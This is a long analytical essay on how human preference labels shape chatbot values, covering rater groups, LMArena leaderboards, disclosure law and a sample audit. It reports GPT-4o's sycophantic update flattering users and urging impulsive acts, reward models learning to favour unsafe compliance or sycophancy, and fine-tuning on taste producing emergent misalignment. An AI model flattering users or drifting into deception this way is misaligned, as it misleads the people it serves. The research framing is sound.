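| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small in absolute terms. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' produced about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. That gap is more than half as large as the whole effect of training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings, which raised the score by only 0.083. The toxicity gap between the male and female versions is relatively smaller, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24, roughly seven times that gap.

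Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models trained on their ratings displayed less of it. Ali and colleagues don't test why, but one possible reason is that DPO learns only from which answer is rated higher. If one group rates every answer a point higher than another group does, both groups put the answers in the same order, and their models should learn the same thing.

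Generous rating could still blur distinctions between answers. Suppose strict raters give a warm answer a 4, a merely polite one a 2 and a cold one a 1, while generous raters give them 5, 5 and 2. A model trained on the strict ratings would learn to prefer warmth to politeness, while one trained on the generous ratings would learn only to avoid being cold, because the warm and polite answers are tied. The second model would come across as less emotionally aware, even though both groups of raters prefer warm answers to cold ones.

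Another possible explanation is the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. If so, a model that learned exactly what Black raters meant by the term could lose points for it. Two human experts mostly agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 50 answers, but this doesn't show whether people from different groups would. Having members of each group score the trained models' answers would be a better test.

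Ali and colleagues report that the differences between rater groups were limited to the trait being rated. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness, for example, were about as toxic as those trained on conservatives' ratings. The traits themselves are still related. In a separate experiment, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness itself, and training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15.

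How researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every toxicity rating lowered the models' toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only the answers all raters agreed on. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information. Keeping every rating also gives the model more labels to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229 while leaving one label per answer, just as a majority vote does.

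### Reversing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues found in their audit of LMArena that visitors usually voted for a model that went along with a harmful request over one that refused. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest contrast between complying and refusing, and trained a small Llama reward model on the relabeled data.

Before any labels were reversed, the reward model picked the safe answer in 8.9 percent of cases on a standard safety test. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 labels were reversed, it scored 46.2 percent. Its scores on other skills, including math and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

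This is strong evidence that a small set of choices can determine how a reward model treats a whole category of requests. It also shows that an audit can find those choices. But reversing a label removes its influence and also trains the model on the opposite preference, so deleting the 1,000 pairs would give a better estimate of how much harm the original votes did. The new model may also have learned to prefer refusals in general, including refusals of harmless requests. Movva and colleagues stopped at the reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a chatbot trained with that model would change.

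### From taste to morals

In most of these experiments, the training data was obviously connected to the value being tested. Preference data would be much harder to check if training on matters of pure taste could also change a model's morals. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

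Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training on bad taste has the same effect. Models with emergent misalignment tend to name unpopular favorites when asked about music, art or atmosphere. Woodruff selected some of these favorites, had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, and built a dataset with no harmful content, in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant gives an unpopular answer. After supervised fine-tuning on this dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 percent of the questions in the standard test.

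Training on a comparison dataset of popular tastes, expressed as forcefully as the unpopular ones, caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The same pattern appeared in an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. These results make it unlikely that merely having opinions caused the misalignment.

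It is less clear what the model learned. It may have inferred that someone who praises music most people hate is probably unpleasant in other ways, much as a model can infer a particular kind of author from blunt writing. Readers of Woodruff's post suggested ways to narrow this down. One proposed having the model admit its tastes with some embarrassment, because a person who shyly confesses to liking an unfashionable band seems more sincere, and less eager to provoke, than one who announces it with a smirk. Another asked whether the model had become evil or just contrarian, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but ethical.

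Crowd ratings are unlikely to reproduce this result directly. Woodruff trained the model to imitate examples that all expressed similar tastes, chosen because misaligned models shared them. Raters mostly reward popular tastes, so ordinary preference data is more like the comparison dataset. A small student test that did use ratings trained half-billion-parameter models on about 600 neutral PRISM comparisons per country. The models did not reliably lean toward the opinions of the country whose ratings they were trained on.

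### Why some labels move a model and others don't

Bhatia and colleagues found that 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs changed a model's stances only modestly, while Movva and colleagues reversed a reward model's behavior with 1,000 LMArena pairs. The value gap between the paired answers explains much of the difference. The LMArena pairs had a sharp contrast in values and a consistent preference, whereas most UltraFeedback pairs lacked that contrast. The test in which GPT-4o always chose the more traditional of PRISM's answers also fits this explanation, because its choices had little effect until the answers became more varied.

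By this reasoning, Community Alignment is more likely than UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF to change a model's values, because its answers were designed to differ in values and raters usually rejected some kinds of answers, such as those that emphasize sustainability. But the chatbot experiments measured stances, safety or tone, and a stance test could easily miss such a change. For example, a chatbot might support climate action when asked about it but never mention the environment when asked which heating system to buy.

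Researchers could test this by training two copies of a chatbot on Community Alignment, one with the original labels and one with the labels randomized only on the pairs that differ in sustainability. They would then ask both chatbots about outfits, heating systems and farming, and count how often each mentions the environment. If the first chatbot mentioned it less often than the second only when asked about outfits, it would have learned what raters find relevant. If it also did so when asked about heating and farming, it would have learned an aversion that few of the raters seem to have had.

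## Evidence from released chatbots and public leaderboards

Outsiders can't train two copies of a commercial chatbot on different labels, but they can study how the released chatbot behaves and how the public votes on it. This evidence is realistic and often comes from very large samples. However, a released chatbot reflects both raters' preferences and its developer's decisions, such as which labels to collect, how much weight to give them and which version to release.

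### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. If a user was deciding whether to take a job in another city, the model might have praised whichever choice they already favored as brave.

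The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users rate one answer at a time, so someone who approves of a flattering answer hasn't necessarily rejected a franker one. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

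This could happen without any change in users' tastes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.2. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. With β at 0.1, preference optimization could produce odds of about 7 to 1 for the frank answer in the first case and 2.7 to 1 for the flattering answer in the second.

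User approval also led OpenAI to release the update. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The training had rewarded sycophancy even though OpenAI's Model Spec, a written guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

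OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to block launches over problems with a model's behavior or personality, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

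OpenAI's update is unusually direct evidence that users' approval can push a released chatbot toward a value its developer rejects. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI said each change may have contributed. Measuring the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would require training the same model without them. Even then, the result would depend on how much weight OpenAI had given the ratings.

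### Style control on the leaderboard

On LMArena, anyone can see how the public's votes affect a ranking. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each chatbot a strength, which it reports as a score. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added four style features to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

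Here s is a chatbot's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature (length, headers, lists or bold text). The coefficient γ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. If voters like long answers, the γ for length should account for their advantage, so that s reflects everything else.

LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total. Twenty extra tokens therefore count as 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. An answer with one extra unit of length would win 56 percent of votes against an otherwise equal answer, while one with an extra unit of lists would win 51 percent. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose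 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

Controlling for style changed some ranks considerably:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better, so controlling for length may remove some credit for real quality from a chatbot's score.

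Style control can't isolate values either. Suppose one chatbot always treats family dilemmas as the user's own business, and voters like this. Because the framing never varies within that chatbot's answers, the regression can't separate it from the chatbot's general quality and includes it in the chatbot's score, s. If the framing instead appears only in bulleted answers, controlling for lists may remove its effect from the score and make a preference about values look like one about layout. Style control also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on them still trains on the original preferences.

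LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added emojis and tone to the site's analysis of style. A Google model rated each answer's tone on a five-level scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time. LMArena attributes the second result to requests such as "Roast me." PRISM's raters, by contrast, favored a neutral, formal tone, although that feature also included avoiding partisan language.

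Tone is as hard to separate from quality as length is. One of LMArena's examples of a negative answer scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, so a voter could reject it for its tone or for its error.

Style's effect on votes also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to using its ordinary formula to rank chatbots that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, for votes collected in a new way, it began correcting for a tendency to favor the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

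### A version of Llama 4 tuned for voters

Once a leaderboard matters commercially, developers have a reason to give voters what they like. In April 2025, Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena then tested the public version, and AiNews reports that it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

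Meta had labeled its entry experimental and said it was optimized for conversation. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

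The difference between the two versions suggests that tuning for voters can greatly improve a model's rank, but it doesn't show which changes mattered. In LMArena's regression, the coefficient for emojis was about −0.004, so the emojis may have accompanied an enthusiastic tone without contributing anything themselves. Longer answers aren't always necessary for a high score, either. Lambert attributes the high scores of the earlier Llama 3 to a more fun personality, with answers that were more succinct and clever than its rivals'.

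The votes also can't show how the style got into the model. Meta could have trained it on people's choices, or its staff could have decided what voters would like and written examples in that style. Either method could produce the same answers, but preference data would have carried the style into the model only in the first case.

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a model scored before its release to be identical to the one the public gets. Developers may still test several unreleased variants privately, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them. A developer who releases the variant with the most votes passes on the voters' tastes, even without training on any preference labels. Arena treats the released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes, which corrects for lucky wins but doesn't remove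 the advantage a variant gains by flattering people.

### Reversing the unsafe votes

Style control does not correct for voters' dislike of refusals, which also affects the ranking. Movva and colleagues reversed unsafe votes both to retrain a reward model and to recalculate the leaderboard. In the recalculated leaderboard, the scores of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

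The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A gain of 112 points would therefore raise a chatbot's expected win rate against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to about 66 percent, and a gain of 50 points would raise it to 57 percent.

As with the reward model, reversing the votes instead of deleting them exaggerates how much they mattered. The new ranking also reflects values, since it replaces the voters' judgment about refusals with the researchers'.

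A chatbot loses points for refusing only if its developer trained it to refuse and voters dislike refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original score therefore reflects both Anthropic's decisions and the voters' preferences, and a more compliant model would have lost fewer points with the same voters.

Voters' preferences can now affect a chatbot's ranking before anyone has voted on it. On July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site launched AutoEval, which ranks new models using a reward model trained on past votes. In a test on models released after April 2026, Arena found a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's scores and those from live votes. Because the reward model reproduces the public's overall ranking so closely, it may also reproduce the public's dislike of refusals.

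### Values in real conversations

Leaderboards show what voters reward, but not which values chatbots express in ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Claude expressed, starting from 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgment than on fact. To protect privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and listed the values in its answers, including implied ones. For example, if a user complained about a poor fit at work and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the answer could count as expressing the value of personal agency.

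The analysis found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time. These rare values included filial piety, the duty to one's parents that Answer B leans toward.

The values Claude expressed also varied with the subject. Relationship advice was associated with "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect," and discussions of controversial history with "historical accuracy." Huang and colleagues measured these associations with a statistic that depends on sample size as well as the strength of the link, so the results don't show how often Claude recommended boundaries to people asking about their families.

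Claude supported users' values in 42.7 percent of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4 percent. In conversations where the user expressed values, Claude supported them about two thirds of the time. In a fifth of the supportive conversations, Claude expressed a value the user had also expressed. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values matched the conversations 98.8 percent of the time. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own answers, because its training emphasized helpfulness. It is also hard to tell from labels such as "clarity" which side Claude takes when people disagree about what matters.

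We also can't tell from the frequencies where a value came from. Anthropic says it chooses a set of preferred behaviors and trains Claude to follow them, so Claude's transparency may come from a written principle. It could also come from raters who liked candid answers, from the pretraining text or from what users asked for. The conversations contain only the answers Claude gave, not the alternatives that raters or developers rejected during training.

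Anthropic published a successor study in 2026. The Decoder reports that it covered 309,815 conversations from May of that year, split evenly among three newer Claude models and 20 languages. It also says the study found systematic differences between models and between languages. To make thousands of values easier to compare, Anthropic reduced them to a few dimensions based on which ones tend to appear together. For example, warm answers were often also encouraging and positive.

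Equal samples prevent the most popular model or language from dominating the results, but they don't make the users alike. People who choose a larger model may bring it harder problems, and people who write in different languages may want different advice. Giving every model the same prompts would remove this difference. But two Claude models can also differ in pretraining, written principles and preference data, so a difference in warmth wouldn't show that raters' preferences caused it. Grouping values that appear together also makes it harder to tell a warm tone from encouragement of whatever the user plans to do.

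### Political slant as users perceive it

Researchers can also ask users whether a chatbot's political answers seem slanted. This can reveal slant that a list of values might miss, since an answer can take no position and still seem partisan because of what it mentions first. But perceived slant also depends on the reader. If conservatives think an answer leans left and liberals think it is balanced, the two groups may have different ideas of balance. It would be better evidence of slant if both groups thought the answer leaned left.

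A slant that everyone perceives in a chatbot may not come from its raters. Reward models trained only on factual truth also tended to lean left. A developer may have tuned the chatbot to satisfy a government's rules on political neutrality, which could hide a slant that raters had rewarded. To find out what the preference data contributed, a developer could have the same people judge the chatbot's answers from before and after preference optimization, without telling them which were which.

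## Whether the value content should be documented or audited

Only a chatbot's developer can compare the model before and after preference optimization, so everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. Documentation describes how people made a dataset, including who the raters were, what instructions they had and which models wrote the candidate answers. An audit measures what the labels reward, for example by estimating how often raters prefer advice that doesn't mention family over advice that does.

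### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about a leading model. Twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its data, including three on who produced new data, what instructions they received, and what pay and protections they had. Four other indicators cover how the company wants its model to behave. Most companies scored far higher on these four than on the twelve about data.

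| Company | Data acquisition | Model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 67% |

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's company files, marks all three indicators about people "Not disclosed" for o3. OpenAI had said only that some data came from users and from "human trainers and researchers." Anthropic was slightly more specific about Claude 4. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* mentions data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their conversations.

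Readers would learn little about values even from a perfect score, because no indicator covers which kinds of answers raters preferred. A company can also earn the point for pay and protections by stating that it isn't aware of them.

Companies have also become less cooperative. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 percent in 2024. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, although the researchers had made several indicators stricter.

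The high scores for behavior partly reflect published rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Critics can dispute specific rules in these documents, and auditors can compare the labels with them. But the documents don't show what training rewarded. For example, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy while the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was rewarding it.

Preference data can also conflict with the written rules when an AI system applies those rules directly. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma rank answers using Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight.

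### Proposals for documenting datasets

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for describing datasets, called a datasheet and modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. In it, a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labeled it, and which uses they recommend or advise against.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year, describe in more detail the variety of language in the data, the people who wrote or spoke it, and the raters who labeled it. A developer could learn from a preference dataset's data statement that nobody who judged answers about caring for parents came from a country where several generations usually live together.

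CrowdWorkSheets, proposed by Mark Díaz and colleagues in 2022, focuses on labeling. It covers how the developer worded the task, whether raters' experience might affect their judgments, how the developer chose and paid the raters, and how individual judgments became final labels. It fits preference data most closely because it would show whether a label reflects one rater's choice or a majority vote in which some raters disagreed.

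None of the three was designed for pairs of answers written by language models. For preference data, the form should also record which models wrote the answers and what prompts they received. Someone who knew everything about Community Alignment's raters could still misread their rejection of sustainability if they didn't know that Llama 3.3 had been told to represent diverse values.

A developer could complete a documentation form, listing every rater's age, country and hourly pay, and still leave out, perhaps because nobody had checked, that the raters usually rejected advice about family obligations.

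### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main rules in Europe, California or US federal purchasing requires a developer to publish which values its preference data reward, though most of them cover preference data in some way.

| Rule | What it asks about preference data | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | That the data exist, and their general type and source | The public |
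| EU technical documentation | How the developer obtained and selected the data, and any methods for detecting bias | Regulators, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources, purpose, approximate size and types of labels | The public |
| US federal purchasing, minimum | Nothing specific | The agency |
| US federal purchasing, optional | Post-training steps that bear on truthfulness or neutrality | The agency |

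The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of data and can describe most private datasets in general terms. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

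Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how little information the template elicits. It lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text and images in the training data, and says feedback from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may be used too. It doesn't describe the raters, their instructions or what they preferred.

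Many required summaries are missing. Earlier in 2026, only four providers had published one, all for small or open models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. By December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries, and its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 46 models that lacked a required one. Enforcement began on August 2. According to the tracker, the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

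The tracker grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary graded so far received a D+ for usefulness, while the small French developer Pleias received an A+. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the grading method. The method focuses on helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, so a high grade doesn't mean that a summary describes preference data well.

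The technical documentation the Act requires goes further, covering how the developer obtained and selected training data, any methods for detecting bias, and what the developer designed the model to optimize for. An official could reasonably ask about rater instructions under these headings, but the public has no right to see the answer. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

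California's AB 2013 counts fine-tuning as training and requires developers to disclose the types of labels in labeled datasets. A developer could comply by saying that each label marks the better of two answers, without saying what raters treated as better. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to take the law seriously, citing the headings and bold-labeled bullets in Anthropic's disclosure, which are typical of Claude's writing. A disclosure that Claude wrote could still be accurate, so the formatting is better evidence of low effort than of concealment.

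The US federal rules apply only to models that agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A December memo from the White House budget director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased answers, and a document summarizing the model, its system or its data. They may also ask about post-training and request the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

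Agencies now have to write these principles into new contracts, and the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff about them in a May letter. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Implicit value commitments can arise without anyone intending them, so this restriction doesn't clearly cover them.

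### Reasons to disclose

People can't agree to a chatbot's leanings if they don't know about them. Few users would read an audit, so publishing one wouldn't secure their consent. But schools, clinics and employers choose chatbots on other people's behalf and have good reason to read one. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers' need for information helps explain why the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

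Raters also have an interest, because someone who chooses a bulleted answer for being easy to read hasn't agreed to teach a chatbot that leaving one's parents is a private decision. Telling raters in advance what the developer will measure could change their choices, so the developer could tell them afterward and let them withdraw their labels.

Disclosure also lets people object. A user who believes children owe their parents care can dispute a written rule to put the user's ambitions first. A tendency that appears only across thousands of answers is much harder to dispute, because each answer looks reasonable on its own. A published finding that raters rejected family-centered advice 62 percent of the time would give that user a specific claim to dispute.

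The best-supported reason to audit preference data is that audits find mistakes. HH-RLHF's raters marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. That would fit earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. A developer who knows about the pattern can add comparisons in which the answer that admits uncertainty is clearly better.

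Developers who reuse public data need such warnings most, since they didn't collect it. A company building a home-energy adviser might choose Community Alignment because its raters come from five countries. It would want to know beforehand how often those raters rejected answers about sustainability. A developer who mixes LMArena with PRISM would want to know that the two datasets' raters disagree about informality, and could then decide which preference to keep.

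### Objections and replies

Publishing detailed records can reveal how individual raters voted. Suppose a developer reports how all 60 raters in a region voted on religion or abortion, then reports separately on the 59 who are under 65. Subtracting one total from the other reveals the remaining person's vote. Developers can refuse to publish results for small groups and let auditors study individual records under confidentiality. This protects raters, but it removes small minorities from the public record, and they may be the people whose values the majority outvoted.

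Companies may also regard rater instructions as trade secrets. A chatbot's personality helps sell it, and a rival could copy the guide that produced it. The European Commission accepted a version of this argument when it decided not to require companies to disclose their exact data mix. But IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about the resources behind its model, including those on data, and Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a company's choice. IBM sells to businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company with a popular chatbot. Even so, a list of what raters rewarded would reveal much less than the instructions and data, and rivals can already study the chatbot's answers.

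Large developers have less reason to object to the cost of an audit. They can run feature discovery on labels they already have, and Movva and colleagues used a small reward model to test the effect of changing labels. Small projects have less money, but several of them wrote better EU summaries than the largest companies. An audit takes more work than a summary, so it would be fair to expect small projects to publish only the inexpensive measurements and leave retraining to companies with many users.

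Agreeing on what to call a value is harder. One reader may describe a feature as "traditional choices that respect authority" while another calls it prudence, so whoever names the feature can make the same raters look deferential or sensible. Auditors can reduce this influence by publishing sample pairs with every name and asking people with opposing views to propose their own names. If the proposed names conflict, the audit should print both. Gaebler and colleagues avoid one such dispute by scoring liberal and conservative arguments separately, which distinguishes an answer that makes both cases from one that makes neither.

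Numbers can also make uncertain findings look exact. An effect of −34 points depends on the prompts, the embedding model and which other features the analysis controls for. Even the yes-or-no transparency scores required judgment, since the index's two scorers initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300. Auditors should publish margins of error and show how the result changes with other reasonable methods. A clean result also doesn't prove that the data is safe, since Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a screen and still misalign a model.

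Politicians could use audits to punish developers whose data favor views they oppose. The federal order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order's use of the word "intentionally" could also discourage developers from checking for a political lean, since a company that has measured one can't easily call it accidental.

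Agencies can already ask for bias tests, however, so secrecy doesn't prevent this pressure. It mostly keeps the public from seeing how a company responded. If a government pushed a developer to change its labels, a public series of audits could reveal the change. The neutrality principle also makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, which gives developers some reason to disclose. The danger would be smaller if independent auditors applied the same tests to every developer and published all their findings, including those that embarrassed either side.

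The last objection is that a model's values may not come from preference data. *Value Drifts* found that standard preference datasets changed models' stances only modestly, and reward models inherit some values from pretraining. Auditing only the preference data could therefore mean examining the wrong stage. This is a good reason to also test the finished chatbot and document the supervised fine-tuning data. But the labels shouldn't be ignored, because reversing 1,000 of them was enough to change how a reward model treated harmful requests. A developer can find out whether the labels affect its own model's values by retraining with different ones.

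These objections support limits on what a developer publishes, but none is a good reason not to audit the data. Describing the raters, instructions and candidate answers takes little work and is useful even if the labels matter less than other data. Publishing measurements of the values in the data is riskier, and is most clearly worthwhile for datasets that others will reuse.

### An audit from start to finish

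Suppose a developer plans to collect 20,000 comparisons about jobs, money and family, and wants to know whether the labels will favor individual ambition over duty to relatives. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per example, the labels would cost about $26,000. The results below are invented.

Before paying any raters, the developer generates 2,000 trial pairs and looks for features that differ between the answers. Many pairs contrast lists with prose, but in only 1 percent does one answer bring in the family while the other doesn't. The full dataset would then have about 200 such pairs. With n pairs, the 95 percent margin of error for a win-rate effect near zero is roughly

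$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

which is about 14 points for 200 pairs. The developer could miss a fairly large preference. Changing the instructions for the model that writes the answers raises the share to 15 percent. That gives 3,000 pairs and a margin of about 4 points. The developer also makes sure that half of the family-centered answers are lists, so that a taste for lists can't pass for a view about families.

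Once the labels arrive, they show that answers that bring in the family win 38 percent of those 3,000 comparisons after controlling for length and layout, an effect of −24 points.

The raters may have been rejecting digressions. To test this, the developer asks reviewers with different views to read only the prompts and mark the ones where family is relevant. They agree that it is relevant in 1,000 of the pairs and irrelevant in the other 2,000.

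| Prompts | Pairs | Family-centered answer wins | Win-rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family judged irrelevant | 2,000 | 35% | −30 |
| Family judged relevant | 1,000 | 44% | −12 |
| All | 3,000 | 38% | −24 |

Relevance explains much of the effect but not all of it. The margin of error for the 1,000 relevant pairs is about 6 points, so chance alone probably didn't produce the −12. The true margin is somewhat wider because each rater judged many pairs. If the reviewers had disagreed about which prompts were relevant, the developer should have calculated the effect under each reviewer's judgments.

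Next, the developer compares raters in the two countries where it recruited them. The original raters judged answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so the developer pays new raters from both countries to judge the same 400 relevant pairs. The family-centered answer wins 52 percent of the time in one country and 36 percent in the other. The average is still 44 percent, but it describes neither group, since the first is about evenly divided and the second clearly prefers advice centered on the individual.

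To find out whether a chatbot learns any of this, the developer then trains five copies on the original labels, five with random labels on the relevant family pairs, and five with random labels on the irrelevant ones. Training five of each shows how much results vary by chance. The developer asks every copy new questions for which family matters and counts how often the answers mention it.

| Labels used in training | Answers that mention family |
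|---|---|
| Original | 20% |
| Random on relevant pairs | 26% |
| Random on irrelevant pairs | 29% |

If the differences are larger than the variation among copies, both groups of labels made the chatbot less likely to mention family. The irrelevant pairs had the larger effect, so the chatbot learned to leave out family, even where it mattered, mostly from the raters' dislike of digressions. If all three versions had given the same result, the developer should have looked for the cause in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

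Finally, the developer publishes sample pairs, the reviewers' instructions, and the results with their margins of error, including results for features that had no effect. If an auditor tests 32 features that raters don't care about, one or two will typically appear significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, and readers can't allow for this if they see only the significant results. The report should also list values that the audit couldn't measure because the answers never differed on them.

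### Remedies and their costs

The developer could change the labels, which is easiest to defend when raters broke a rule the developer had already published, such as one against helping with violence. No published rule covers how much a job-seeker should think about aging parents, so reversing those labels would replace the raters' view with the developer's. A more modest remedy is to have raters judge the 1,000 relevant pairs again with clearer instructions, for about $1,300. Deleting the irrelevant pairs would stop the chatbot from learning too much from them but also remove evidence that people dislike digressions.

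Collecting more varied answers adds information without overruling anyone. Asking models for diverse values worked well for Zhang and colleagues, but it can produce answers that focus on irrelevant themes, as seems to have happened in Community Alignment. Developers should ask for answers that weigh relevant considerations differently, then check a sample before buying labels. Someone also has to decide which values the answers should cover.

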